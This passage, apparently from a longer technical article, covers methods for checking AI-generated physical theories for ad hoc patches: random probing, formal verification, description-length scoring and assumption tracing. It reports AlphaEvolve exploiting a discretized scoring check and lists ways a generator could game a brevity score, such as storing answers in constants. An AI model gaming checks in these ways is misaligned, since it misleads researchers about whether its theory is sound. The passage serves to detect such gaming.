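A new limit may be wrong, because no one else has checked it. The Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk reports that the TheoPhysEval team first graded Astra at nearly 90%, then at 98% after the experts corrected subtle errors in their own solutions. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, had written one of the faulty answers. A checker who made the same kind of mistake would reject a correct theory, so at least two people should derive a new limit independently before anyone uses it. They should also use it soon, because it may appear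 in print, as one TheoPhysEval answer did after the experiments had finished.

A theory with a regime patch can pass a check against even a correct and secret limit of this kind, because the generator can copy the whole established theory into the patch. Every consequence of the established theory then holds throughout the patched regime, including consequences nobody has derived yet. A newly derived limit can catch a generator that patched its theory to match a list of famous results, but not one that copied all of general relativity and switched to a different theory at high energies.

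## Probing at random across continuous ranges of conditions

A list of limits, even a secret one, gives the generator only a finite number of places to patch the theory. A checker can instead use probes, each of which tests the theory at one set of conditions drawn at random from a continuous range. Even a generator with access to every established result can't predict which conditions will be drawn.

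A fixed grid of test points offers less protection than random probing. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) report a "cheating phenomenon" they saw while using AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for mathematical constructions by rewriting programs. Some constructions had to meet a condition everywhere, such as never being negative, but the scoring program tested only a discrete version of the condition, and the system exploited the difference. They don't say how often this happened.

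### How many probes it takes

Suppose a theory is wrong by more than the tolerance over a share p of the conditions that the checker samples. One random probe misses the defect with probability 1 − p, so N independent probes all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. To bring that probability down to 5%, the checker needs

N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works for small p because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. A defect that covers 10% of the conditions takes about 30 probes to find, and one that covers 1% takes about 300.

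The formula also implies that after N passes and no failures, the checker can be 95% confident that the theory fails over less than 3/N of the sampled range, which is 1% after 300 passes. That 1% could still contain the conditions that matter most. The formula holds only if the generator committed to the theory before the checker drew the conditions. A generator that hides a defect on purpose can also make p arbitrarily small.

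The three radiation laws show how much the result of a check depends on which values of x are sampled. Suppose the checker has correct reference values for every x from 0.001 to 1,000 and allows an error of 5%. The smooth interpolation is Planck's law multiplied by (1 + x)(1 − e^(−x))/x. This factor is above 1.05 from x = 0.107 to x = 20, so the interpolation fails in that range. The conditional law fails from x = 0.097, just below its switch, to x = 3.0.

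The table gives the share of the range that fails and the number of probes needed for a 95% chance of finding the failure. The last row is an invented defect at high x, included for comparison.

| Defect | Sampled evenly in log x | Sampled evenly in x | Half the probes from each, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth interpolation | 38%, 7 probes | 2.0%, 150 probes | 20%, 14 probes |
| Conditional law | 25%, 11 probes | 0.29%, 1,032 probes | 13%, 23 probes |
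| An error between x = 900 and x = 1,000 | 0.76%, 392 probes | 10%, 29 probes | 5.4%, 55 probes |

Sampling evenly in x does badly at catching the two false laws because 98% of the probes land above x = 20, where a hot body gives off practically no light and both laws agree with Planck's. Sampling evenly in log x gives each factor of ten the same share of the probes. This suits limit checks because patched theories tend to go wrong in the transition between regimes, which here is around x = 1.

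No distribution is best for every defect, as the last row shows. Drawing half the probes from each of two distributions limits the harm from a poor choice, because the share of probes that fail is then at least half of what the better distribution would give. The checker should choose the distribution based on the physics and report it with the result, since "passed 300 random probes" means little without it.

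The checker can also spread the probes out by drawing one random x from each factor of ten. Six probes are then certain to catch both false laws, because the interpolation fails everywhere between 1 and 10 and the conditional law fails everywhere between 0.1 and 1. The exact positions are still random, so the generator can't place an error to avoid them.

### When one probe is almost a proof

For some formulas, mathematicians can guarantee that p is large. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma provides such a guarantee for polynomials, which are sums of terms such as 3x²y. The degree d of a polynomial is the largest total power in any term, so 3x²y has degree 3. If a polynomial is not zero everywhere, and a value for each variable is drawn independently and uniformly from a finite set S of numbers, the polynomial equals zero with probability at most d/|S|, where |S| is the size of S. With one variable,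 this is because a polynomial of degree d equals zero at no more than d points.

To use the lemma, the checker subtracts the established result from the theory's prediction and tests whether the difference is zero. If the difference has degree 6 and each variable is a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, one probe has at most a 0.6% chance of missing a real difference, and two independent probes have at most a 0.0036% chance of both missing it. The method also works for ratios of polynomials, such as the simpler adsorption laws, once the checker multiplies out the denominators.

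Random probing works on low-degree polynomials because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. A generator therefore can't make one that is correct throughout one region and wrong in the next. This limit doesn't apply to rules with conditionals. For example, a rule that matches the established result at every whole number from 1 to 1,000 except 437 passes a single random probe 99.9% of the time.

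A narrow bump has nearly the same effect. The one that the generator added to Wien's law is never exactly zero, but a short distance from its centre it is far below any practical tolerance. Tolerances weaken the guarantee even for polynomials. The polynomial x¹⁰ is zero only at x = 0, but it stays below 0.001 for all x between 0 and 0.5. A checker could accept only low-degree polynomials and use exact arithmetic, but this would also rule out Planck's law, which contains an exponential.

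### What else to vary

A checker can also draw conditions other than the control parameter at random. In Nguyen's cosmology project, for example, testing more length scales would not have exposed the tuned constant α, so the checker would have needed to draw a different universe.

Density functionals raise the same issue with electron spin. *Agentic Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Density Functionals* (2026) describes a system in which one AI component plans a functional and another codes it. The plan may give formulas for equal numbers of the two spins even though the functional has to handle any mixture, and the coding component must then pick the right version. Probes of systems with equal numbers of the two spins would not reveal a wrong choice, however many densities they covered.

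The checker can also vary the path to the limit. *Agentic AI for Density-Functional Development* (2026) describes an AI workflow that revises the r2SCAN functional and has to keep the 16 exact constraints that r2SCAN satisfies. The workflow checks several of them along artificial paths, for example by steadily raising or lowering the density. For four of the scaling relations, it also measures how far a candidate departs from the relation and includes that in the candidate's score, which gives more information than a pass or fail at the end of the path. But a search can still fit a fixed path. The Tao–Mo functional gives different answers depending on which of two quantities goes to zero first, so a checker who sampled paths with different rates for the two would probably have found the fault.

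A checker can also change the units or coordinates and see whether the theory's predictions stay consistent, much as Helff and colleagues did by renaming the trains in their puzzles. For example, rotating the axes can't change an orbit. These probes need no reference value, so they can be used in the gap between established regimes. However, they miss any patch written in terms of a dimensionless parameter such as x.

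Varying several parameters together finds errors that testing each one separately misses, but the number of probes needed rises quickly. If a defect appears only when each of three parameters is in a particular tenth of its range, it covers a thousandth of the combinations, and the checker needs about 3,000 random probes for a 95% chance of hitting it. Varying one parameter at a time takes far fewer probes but may never encounter the defect, because the other two stay at their default values.

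### A continuous family of gravity theories

Physicists already test theories of gravity using a continuous family of possible predictions instead of a list. The parametrized post-Newtonian formalism describes what a theory predicts where gravity is weak and bodies move slowly compared with light, as in the solar system. It covers metric theories, in which gravity is the curvature of space and time and all freely falling bodies follow the same paths. Ten parameters summarise such a theory's predictions. The two best known are γ (unrelated to the Lorentz factor), which measures how much space curvature a mass produces, and β, which measures how far gravitational effects depart from simply adding up. Both equal 1 in general relativity.

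The checker works out γ and β from the theory's equations. If the other eight parameters have their general-relativity values, the predictions for many experiments follow from these two numbers:

- Light grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds × (1 + γ)/2.
- Mercury's orbit turns by an extra 43 arcseconds per century × (2 + 2γ − β)/3.

A wrong theory can pass a single test. With γ = 0.5 and β = 0, the second formula gives exactly 43 arcseconds, which matches Mercury's orbit. But the first formula gives 1.31 arcseconds for the bending of starlight instead of 1.75, so the theory fails that test. Adjusting β can't compensate for a wrong γ there, because β has no effect on the bending of light.

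The best-known measurement of γ comes from radio signals that passed near the Sun while travelling to and from the Cassini spacecraft in 2002. Bruno Bertotti and his colleagues found γ − 1 = (2.1 ± 2.3) × 10⁻⁵, which constrains whole families of rivals to general relativity. Brans–Dicke theory, for example, replaces Newton's gravitational constant with a field that can vary from place to place, and has an adjustable number ω. It predicts γ = (1 + ω)/(2 + ω), so it approaches general relativity as ω grows. The Cassini result requires ω to be greater than about 40,000.

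Random probes can test whether γ and β are constants of the theory. The checker draws light paths at random distances from the Sun and orbits of random size and shape, then calculates each effect directly from the theory's equations. A patch tuned to light that grazes the Sun would need a γ that changes with distance, and the other paths would reveal the change. But a theory patched to copy general relativity wherever gravity is weak would still pass, because it gives γ = β = 1 everywhere in the solar system, whatever it predicts for black holes.

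### Searching for the worst point

Random probes are inefficient when failures are rare, because nearly all of them test conditions where the theory works. An adversarial search uses the results so far to choose the next probe. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) tested AI agents in simulated driving and humanoid walking. It trained a predictor to estimate which starting conditions were likely to cause a failure, and tested those first. This found failures with 198 times fewer samples than random testing in one task and 3,100 times fewer in the other. Reliably finding even one failure by random testing could take more resources than training the agent.

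To test the radiation laws, a search could start at a random x and move in whichever direction the error grows. For the interpolation, it climbs to an error of 30% near x = 1.8. For the conditional law, it moves down from higher x to the switch, where the prediction is 90% too low. But if a law is correct except for one narrow bump, the error is flat almost everywhere, so the search has no slope to follow and does no better than random probing. A checker who can read the formula can do better by placing probes on both sides of every conditional and at the centre of every bump.

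An adversarial search can also find failures that don't matter. Pederson and Burke (2023), in *The difference between molecules and materials*, searched for violations of exact conditions in density functionals, including the rule that correlation energy is never positive. The popular functional LYP violated this rule where the density changes steeply. They then constructed an imaginary two-electron cloud whose density changed steeply throughout its interior. LYP gave it a correlation energy of +85 thousandths of a hartree (the atomic unit of energy), while PBE, a functional designed to satisfy the rule, gave −21.

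In real atoms and molecules, regions that steep contribute almost nothing to the energy, and chemists have used LYP successfully in more than 100,000 applications. Pederson and Burke conjecture that LYP would not give a positive correlation energy for any realistic system. Whether the failure counts against LYP therefore depends on the conditions it is meant to cover. If an AI-generated theory is claimed to hold for every possible density, one hypothetical density where it fails is enough to refute that claim.

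*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) proposes searching for the most probable failure of a safety-critical system, such as an aircraft, because a thorough enough search can almost always find some failure. A checker of theories could likewise weight each failure by how often its conditions occur in nature, but this would obscure failures under the rare conditions that a new theory may have been proposed to explain.

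### Proving a condition over a whole range

Formal verification covers every value between the test points. One method is interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges of numbers and produces bounds that hold for every value inside them. Suppose a checker wants to prove that Planck's law stays close to x² when x is small. Their ratio is x/(e^x − 1). For x between 0.010 and 0.011, the numerator lies in that range and the denominator lies between 0.01005 and 0.01107, so the ratio must lie between 0.90 and 1.10.

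These bounds are correct but loose, since the true ratio stays close to 0.995. Between 0.0100 and 0.0101 they tighten to 0.985 and 1.005. By splitting the range finely enough, the checker can prove any strict inequality that holds for the ratio. It cannot miss a bump inside a piece, because the bounds hold at every point in the piece. *Nondegeneracy of the Sadovskii vortex* (2026) uses this technique in a proof about fluid motion, with a finite set of intervals that covers the whole range.

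Splitting takes more computation as the formula becomes more complex and the number of variables grows. Helal, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Verifying Exact Conditions for Implementations of Density Functional Approximations*, tested how much such proofs can cover for real functionals. Their program, XCVerifier, uses a solver called dReal to search a given range for inputs that break the condition. If dReal proves there are none, the condition holds throughout the range. If dReal reports a possible violation, the program checks it, because dReal works with a slightly relaxed version of the condition and can raise false alarms. After a possible violation or a two-hour timeout, the program halves the range of each variable and tries again on the pieces.

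Helal and colleagues applied seven conditions to five functionals. Four of the 35 combinations didn't apply, and the other 31 turned out as follows.

| Result | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Condition proved over the whole range | 7 |
| Violation found | 6 |
| Condition proved over part of the range, the rest undecided | 7 |
| Nothing decided | 11 |

XCVerifier could not decide any of the seven conditions for SCAN. The SCAN code involves more than 1,000 operations, and dReal timed out on even the simplest condition, including after the researchers made the range 32 times smaller. The evidence that SCAN meets these conditions therefore still comes from sampling. Pederson and Burke had tested it on a dense grid and found no violations, and they treat a condition as satisfied when a grid search finds none. Where XCVerifier could decide a condition, its result matched their grid search.

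Pederson and Burke also found that enforcing a condition at SCAN's limits doesn't guarantee that it holds between them. SCAN's designers enforced one inequality, which governs how correlation energy changes when the density is squeezed or stretched, only at the two extremes. SCAN also satisfies the inequality in between, but adjusting the constants that the designers fitted can produce violations.

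XCVerifier also can't check a limit at infinity directly, because its proofs cover only a bounded range. One of the seven conditions includes the value of a function at infinitely low density, where the radius of the space available to each electron is infinite. Following Pederson and Burke, XCVerifier sets this radius to 100 instead, so a functional that violated the condition only beyond 100 would pass. The checker can avoid this by substituting a variable that stays finite, such as one divided by the radius, if the formula is still defined when that variable reaches zero.

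Passing many tests can also be a first step towards a general proof. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) stresses that AlphaEvolve does not itself turn success on finitely many tests into a general statement. Georgiev and colleagues added that step for one problem, which concerns small sets that contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a construction that worked for many prime numbers, a second AI system wrote a proof covering a whole class of primes, and a third translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. All three steps worked in three dimensions, but in four dimensions the proof was too hard for the third system, and the mathematicians had to check it by hand.

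*AI-assisted formal proofs for static and time-dependent density functional theory on lattices* (2026) also uses Lean to prove theorems about simplified models in which electrons move between fixed sites, including results on when the density determines the potential acting on the electrons. Each theorem holds for every case its statement covers, but it concerns the exact theory and doesn't test an approximate functional that an AI system proposes.

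### What a probe is compared with

Every probe needs a reference value, except tests of symmetry or of a general condition. Even in established fields, one can be hard to find. From their experience maintaining a standard library of functionals, Lehtola and Marques report in *Reproducibility of density functional approximations* (2023) that widely used programs contain different versions of the same functionals, including PBE, and that these versions give different total energies. A checker with a very tight tolerance could fail a correct implementation because the reference program uses another version.

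A harder problem is that there may be no reference between the established regimes. In the worked example, correct values were available at every x, but the checker described earlier knows only the Rayleigh–Jeans law, accurate to 1% up to x = 0.02, and Wien's law, accurate to 1% above x = 4.6. The next table repeats the calculation with probes drawn only from those two regimes, evenly in log x, and uses the known laws as the reference. It includes the earlier point patch, which adds a narrow bump at x = 0.01 to Wien's law.

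| Law | Share of the established regimes that fails | Probes for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Wien's law with a bump at x = 0.01 | 35% | 7 |
| Smooth interpolation | 18% | 16 |
| Conditional law | 0% | No number is enough |

The point patch fails quickly because it is wrong nearly everywhere below x = 0.02. The interpolation fails because it is a careless regime patch, more than 5% above Wien's law until x reaches 20. The conditional law is a complete regime patch that equals the reference at every point the checker can test, so p is zero and (1 − p)^N is 1 for every N. Adversarial search and formal verification don't help, since both would only confirm the match.

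Sometimes a checker has a measurement that covers the gap but doesn't give a value at each point in it. Before Planck found his law, physicists had measured the total energy a hot body radiates across all frequencies. In the units used here, the correct total is π⁴/15, or 6.49. The interpolation gives 8, which is 23% too high, and the conditional law gives 6.00, which is 7.6% too low, so both fail at a tolerance of 5%.

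But a total is only one number, and a generator with access to it can adjust one constant to match. Moving the conditional law's switch from x = 0.1 to about x = 1.32 gives the right total, although just below the switch the law then gives about twice the correct value. The move changes the law only between x = 0.1 and x = 1.32, where the checker has no reference value.

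## Using description length to find terms added only to pass

The conditional radiation law passes every probe in the established regimes, but it takes more symbols to write down than Planck's law does. A checker can measure that difference without any reference value in the gap. The minimum description length principle, which the statistician Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, turns it into a score. It prefers the theory with the smallest total:

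total length = bits to write down the theory + bits to write down the data, given the theory

In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald gives the example of a table of heights and the times objects took to fall from them. Sending Newton's formula, the heights, and the small errors in its predicted times takes far fewer bits than sending the table digit by digit. A polynomial with one coefficient for each measurement would leave no errors to send, but sending its coefficients would use up the bits saved. An extra term is therefore worth including only if it saves more bits in the data than it adds to the theory.

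### The score used in exhaustive symbolic regression

Most symbolic regression programs look through only some of the possible formulas and can miss the best one. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, instead generate every formula up to a set size from a chosen list of symbols. They fit each formula's constants to the data and rank the formulas by this description length:

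L = −ln ℒ + k ln n + Σ ln c_j + Σ (½ ln I_i + ln |θ_i|) − (p/2) ln 3

Natural logarithms give the length in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. The terms are:

- **−ln ℒ** is the cost of the data. ℒ is the probability of the measurements according to the formula. If the measurement errors follow a bell curve, a measurement that lies d standard errors from the prediction adds d²/2 nats, apart from a constant that is the same for every formula.
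- **k ln n** is the cost of the formula's structure. The formula has k symbols, of which n are different, and picking one of n symbols takes ln n nats.
- **Σ ln c_j** is the cost of whole numbers that appear when the program simplifies a formula, such as the 4 in e^(4x).
- **The remaining terms** are the cost of the p adjustable constants. θ_i is the value of a constant, and I_i, its Fisher information, measures how sharply the fit worsens as the constant moves away from its best value.

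The last part of the description length depends on how many digits of each constant are kept. Rounding a constant to steps of size Δ worsens the fit by IΔ²/24 nats on average, but larger steps need fewer digits. The total is smallest when Δ = √(12/I). A constant that the data determine to within 1% then adds about 6 bits to the total, and each further digit adds 3.3 bits. A constant that needs very precise tuning therefore adds more bits than one that works over a wide range.

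### Bayesian probability and the shortest program

Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, shows that this score is close to a Bayesian calculation. If formulas with more symbols start with a lower probability, L is approximately the negative logarithm of a formula's probability given the data, up to a constant. Each extra bit halves that probability. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common shortcut, penalizes adjustable constants but not operations, so it would not penalize the extra factor (1 + x) in the smooth interpolation.

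The ideal version of the principle would use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints the data. No program can compute this length for all data. A checker can show that a theory is longer than necessary by finding a shorter one that fits the data equally well, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists.

Practical methods therefore use a more limited language than a general programming language. Exhaustive symbolic regression can find the shortest description in its own language, but only for small formulas of one variable. According to Desmond, a full search typically stops at 10 symbols and takes about 200 processor-hours. Such a search could cover a single radiation law but not a theory of many equations.

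### Counting bits for the radiation laws

Suppose the checker's language has 12 symbols: x, a number, and ten operations (addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, powers, exponentials, logarithms, negation, "less than" and "if–then–else"). Each symbol takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits to encode. Planck's law, x³/(e^x − 1), uses eight symbols: division, power, x, 3, subtraction, exponential, x and 1.

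The table leaves out the few bits needed to encode the numbers' values. Its last two columns show what a single measurement with a 5% error would add if it agreed exactly with Planck's law.

| Law | Symbols | Bits for the law | Extra bits from a measurement at x = 0.2 | Extra bits from a measurement at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planck's law | 8 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth interpolation | 11 | 39 | 2 | 25 |
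| Conditional law | 14 | 50 | 193 | 5 |

At x = 2, for example, the interpolation is 30% too high, which is 5.9 standard errors. Half the square of that is 17.6 nats, or 25 bits.

Without a measurement in the gap, the interpolation is 11 bits longer than Planck's law and the conditional law is 22 bits longer. Bartlett and colleagues' way of counting n gives nearly the same differences, 10 and 21 bits. But writing the false laws with a division by e^x instead of a multiplication by e^(−x) makes each one symbol shorter, which removes a third of the interpolation's extra length. Description length therefore penalizes crude patches clearly but smooth ones only slightly. One measurement at x = 2 counts more than twice as much against the interpolation as its extra length does.

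Even a crude patch can improve the score if the checker has no better theory to compare it with. Wien's law has 7 symbols. Adding the narrow bump at x = 0.01 brings it to 21, which adds 50 bits, plus about 17 for the values 0.01 and 0.001. But without the bump, Wien's law misses a measurement at x = 0.01 by 20 standard errors, which adds 283 bits. The patched law scores better than the unpatched one. It loses only if Planck's law is also a candidate, and then by more than 60 bits. A checker who scores only the submitted theory would miss this, so it is useful to search for rival formulas.

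### Short formulas for gravity in galaxies

A study of galaxies shows how description length and known limits can disagree on real data. Stars and gas in the outer parts of galaxies move faster than Newton's law of gravity predicts from the visible matter. Most astronomers attribute this to unseen dark matter. Modified Newtonian Dynamics (MOND), which the physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed in 1983, instead changes the law at very low accelerations.

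The data relate g_bar, the acceleration Newton's law predicts from the visible matter, to g_obs, the acceleration astronomers infer from the observed motion. In *One Law To Rule Them All*, Lelli, McGaugh and colleagues (2016) found that the two agree at high accelerations and differ below about 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. This pattern is called the radial acceleration relation.

MOND specifies only the two ends of the relation, much as the Rayleigh–Jeans and Wien laws do for radiation. At high accelerations g_obs = g_bar, and at low accelerations g_obs = √(g_bar g₀), where g₀ is a new constant of nature. An interpolating function joins them, and the basic theory doesn't say which one to use. Two common choices are:

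- the simple function: g_obs = g_bar/2 + √(g_bar²/4 + g_bar g₀)
- the exponential function: g_obs = g_bar/(1 − e^(−√(g_bar/g₀)))

Desmond, Bartlett and Ferreira (2023), in *On the functional form of the radial acceleration relation*, tested whether such functions best describe the data. They used 2,696 measurements from 147 galaxies and about 22 million formulas of up to nine symbols. The table converts their results to bits. The double power law has four adjustable constants, which let it take any slope at each end. MOND predicts an external field effect, in which a galaxy's internal motions depend on the gravity of its surroundings.

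| Formula | Extra bits for misfit | Bits for structure | Bits for constants | Total above the best formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best formula found | 0 | 21 | 20 | 0 |
| Double power law | 39 | 26 | 27 | 50 |
| Simple function | 89 | 27 | 6 | 81 |
| Exponential function | 96 | 23 | 6 | 84 |
| Simple function with external field effect | 58 | 202 | 8 | 227 |
| Standard function (1983) | 490 | 40 | 6 | 495 |

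The best formula won mainly because it fitted better. It used 89 fewer bits for misfit and 6 fewer for structure than the simple function, but 15 more for its constants.

 With both accelerations in units of 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared, and x standing for g_bar, the best formula is:

g_obs = 0.84 (|x − 0.02|^0.38 + x)

This formula has neither of MOND's limits. At high accelerations it gives 84% of the Newtonian value, so a limit check against planetary orbits would reject it. At low accelerations it approaches a constant instead of falling as √g_bar. Of the ten best formulas, four recovered Newton's law exactly at high accelerations and one had MOND's slope at low accelerations.

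The formula also has a kink at x = 0.02, as do the next five. Desmond and colleagues suggest that a kink is the simplest way to change the slope sharply, and they doubt that the behaviour of these formulas at low accelerations is reliable. The scoring rule further reduced the description length the kink added, because the program put an absolute value inside every power and square root without counting it as a symbol. The best formula needs that uncounted absolute value to be defined below x = 0.02.

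### What the score does when the true law is known

To find out whether the missing limits were evidence against MOND, Desmond and colleagues generated artificial data from the exponential function, keeping the accelerations and error sizes of the real measurements. Fifteen formulas still had a shorter description length than the function that produced the data. The best, 0.0091 + 0.63x + √x, was 9 bits shorter but gives only 63% of the Newtonian value at high accelerations. Of the ten best, only two had MOND's slope at low accelerations and only one recovered Newton's law at high accelerations.

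The real data therefore can't settle the question. Desmond and colleagues recommend measurements over a wider range of accelerations, because more measurements of the same kind would not be enough to rank the true function first. A checker can also use limits that other evidence has established. For example, rejecting every formula that fails Newton's law before ranking the rest by length would have removed the winner in both the real and the artificial data.

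Bartlett and colleagues had found the same weakness in formulas for the expansion of the universe. The standard law is H² = a + b(1 + z)³, where H is the expansion rate, a and b are constants, and z is the redshift, which is larger for more distant objects. For data on 1,590 exploding stars, the formula H² = a(1 + z)^(1+z) had a description length 7 bits shorter. The two formulas nearly agree up to the z² term of their series, which Bartlett and colleagues think may be a coincidence. They diverge at redshifts above about 1, where there are few data.

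They also estimated how many measurements it would take to select the standard law if it were true. With the 20% errors typical of one kind of measurement, it would take about 1,000, and the real set had 32. With 5% errors, ten would be enough. Making measurements more precise therefore helps identify the true law more than adding imprecise ones.

### Deleting one term at a time

A total score doesn't show which part of a theory is the patch. For that, the checker can delete terms individually:

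1. Write out all the theory's definitions, so that no term is hidden inside another symbol.
2. Delete one term, or replace a factor with 1, and refit the remaining constants.
3. Run all the limit checks again and record which ones fail.
4. Compare the predictions before and after under all other conditions that the theory covers, and record what changes.

Nguyen applied only the third step of the test to the constant α in the cosmology program, and that step can't distinguish a patch from a real term. The table shows the full test applied to the radiation laws.

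| Deleted part | Check that fails | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| The bump added to Wien's law | Low end, at x = 0.01 | Nothing outside a narrow range around x = 0.01 |
| The x² branch of the conditional law | Low end | Nothing above x = 0.1 |
| The term x²e^(−x) in the smooth interpolation | Low end | The middle: the error at x = 2 shrinks from 30% to 14% |
| The −1 in Planck's law | Low end | The middle: the error at x = 2 grows from 0 to 14% |

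The bump and the x² branch look like patches because they affect little besides the check they repair. The last two rows are harder to tell apart. Both deletions leave Wien's law, so they cause the same check to fail and change the prediction between the limits. Only a measurement in that range shows that the −1 improves the prediction at x = 2 and the interpolation's extra term makes it worse.

Deleting a term can also show that no check depends on it. *CosmoAgent* (Alexander, Gouskos and colleagues, 2026) had language models search for theories of gravity by choosing from 141 possible terms. A separate program fitted each theory to data on the expansion of the universe. One theory from the Claude Sonnet 5 search contained a term with a coefficient of 0.0001. Deleting that term and rescaling the theory's field and constants gives exactly the same physics, yet the program had counted the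 coefficient as an adjustable constant.

A theory from the Qwen 3.7 Max search had a term that vanishes in a perfectly uniform universe. All the fits assumed such a universe, so deleting the term would not make any of them fail, but it would change the theory's predictions for small departures from uniformity. The term is not a patch, since the theory doesn't need it to pass any check, but the checks don't test whether it is right.

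Deleting terms one at a time can miss a patch that the theory contains twice. If either of two terms is enough to pass a check, deleting one leaves the result unchanged. The checker should therefore also delete terms in pairs, or keep deleting unneeded terms until deleting any remaining term would change a result.

### How the choice of language changes the result

A formula's length depends on which operations have their own symbol. In Desmond's example, tan(x) is shorter than sin(x)/cos(x) if the language includes the tangent function. The same choice can reverse the ranking of the radiation laws. Many scientific software libraries include the incomplete gamma function Γ(2, x), which equals (1 + x)e^(−x). If the checker adds this function to the language, the smooth interpolation becomes x²Γ(2, x), which has seven symbols and is about 4 bits shorter than Planck's law.

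A theorem limits this problem. Grünwald explains that the shortest descriptions of the same data in two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a constant, however much data there is. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) adds that enough data will override a preference due to the language. But limit checks often provide little data, and Grünwald warns that with small samples the choice of theory may depend on arbitrary details of the language. A checker should fix the language before seeing the theory, repeat the count in a few other reasonable languages, and ignore differences that disappear when the language changes.

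Desmond's review also describes a case in which the shortest formula was physically implausible. Cosmologists think the early universe went through a brief period of very rapid expansion, called inflation, and they describe its energy by a function of a field φ. Only three measured numbers constrain this function. The search ranked exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))) first because it has only six symbols, but this formula is unlikely to follow from a sensible theory of particles.

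Desmond then replaced the preference for few symbols with one learned from a catalogue of published inflation theories. This favoured combinations of operations that physicists had used before, and the top-ranked formula became a constant times (ln φ)² plus another constant. That formula looks more like physics, but the method has a drawback for checking AI-generated theories. A language model trained on the same publications could write patches in a familiar style that score well, while a correct theory with an unfamiliar form would score badly.

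### True laws that are long

Selecting theories by description length can rule out a correct theory because it is complicated. Desmond and colleagues generated a second set of artificial data from the simple function with the external field effect, which takes 59 symbols to write. The true law fitted these data almost as well as the best short formula, but its description was 187 bits longer.

On the real data, adding the external field effect to the simple function improved the fit by 31 bits and required one extra constant. BIC, which penalises only the constant, clearly favoured the addition. Description length, which also penalises structure, counted 146 bits against it. Desmond (2023), in *The underlying radial acceleration relation*, later found weak evidence for the effect in a fuller analysis of the same galaxies. MOND predicts the effect for reasons unrelated to this fit, so the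 term's length alone is a poor reason to call it a patch.

A patch can also be shorter than the correct repair. In Nguyen's project, α would have taken about 13 bits, roughly 6 for a two-digit value and 7 for the two symbols that attach it to the formula. The correct repair took three lines of code. A checker who compared only the lengths of the two repairs would probably have kept α.

### A generator rewarded for brevity

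Using description length as a reward gives the generator a reason to shorten its theory on paper without making it simpler. It could do so in several ways:

- **Hiding terms in definitions.** A generator could define B(x) as the conditional law and submit "B(x)" as its theory, which has two symbols and costs 7 bits. The checker can prevent this by charging for each definition once. A definition then saves bits only if the theory uses it repeatedly.
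- **Storing answers in a constant.** A constant with 60 digits can hold 20 three-digit test results, which a short formula could read out. Many programs count any constant as one symbol. A charge of 3.3 bits per digit would bring the cost to about 200 bits.
- **Using operations that cost nothing.** The absolute value in the galaxy study shows how a search can benefit from an uncounted operation without anyone intending it.
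- **Covering fewer conditions.** A theory that excludes difficult measurements has fewer errors to describe. The checker should therefore choose the data and charge every theory for all of them.
- **Leaving out true terms.** A generator might drop a real but small effect because the term costs more bits than it saves in the available data.

The checker can reduce these incentives by keeping the score out of the generator's reward and applying it only to finished theories, but this doesn't remove the effect of a long search. Alexander and colleagues ran eight searches that produced 8,000 proposals in total. They ranked theories by the Akaike information criterion, which adds a fixed penalty for each adjustable constant but none for the number of theories tried. The best theory beat the standard model of cosmology by the equivalent of 2.4 bits. Naming one of 8,000 equally likely proposals takes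 13 bits, so even a rough penalty for the search would cancel that advantage. Alexander and colleagues don't claim that the data favour the new theory, and they suggest using description length to account for the search.

Inserting a known limit into a theory doesn't always make its formula longer. Planck's law has the same eight symbols whether the generator inserted the classical limit or derived it from the theory's assumptions. Only the derivation differs, and counting the symbols in the final formula doesn't measure it.

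## Requiring the limit to follow from the theory's own assumptions

A checker has to compare derivations instead of formulas to tell whether a limit was inserted or follows from the theory's assumptions. In one derivation of Planck's law, the generator multiplies the classical average energy of a light wave, kT, by a free function g(x) and sets g(0) = 1. In another, it assumes that a wave of frequency ν can hold energy only in steps of hν, where h is Planck's constant. When the steps are much smaller than kT, they make almost no difference, so the average energy approaches the classical value with no further assumption. The same steps also give Wien's law at high frequencies.

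Checkers sometimes require a theory to have "no added terms". They can make this requirement testable by tracing which assumptions each limit depends on. Read literally, the requirement would rule out every theory, because someone added every term in it.

### The assumption trace

The checker, or the generator under the checker's supervision, works through four steps:

1. List every assumption, constant, definition and approximation in the theory, and split any entry that makes two claims.
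2. For each limit, record which entries its derivation uses. Remove the entries one at a time, and cross out any that the derivation works without.
3. Mark every entry that serves one limit and nothing else.
4. Count the constants that known results fixed, and compare that number with the number of independent results the theory recovers.

The trace marks g(0) = 1 in the first derivation of Planck's law because only the low-frequency limit depends on it. It marks nothing in the second derivation because both limits and everything between them depend on the energy steps. The second step resembles the term-deletion test but removes premises instead of terms, so it can find an inserted limit that leaves no extra term in the final formula.

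A generator could hide a marked entry's purpose by also citing the entry in derivations that don't need it. Removing the entry exposes this, because those derivations still work without it. A generator could also combine an assumption used for only one limit with one that every derivation uses. For example, "Waves hold energy in steps of hν and obey the classical law at low frequencies" would appear in every derivation as a single entry, but only one limit uses its second half. Splitting such entries into separate assumptions prevents this.

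For the count in the fourth step, two results are independent only if neither can be derived from the other using established physics. A free function such as g counts as many constants rather than one, because the generator can shape it to fit many results.

A mark doesn't show that an entry is false, only that it needs some other justification before the limit can support the theory.

### General relativity: one constant and four results

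The field equations of general relativity relate the curvature of space and time to the matter in it:

G_μν = κT_μν

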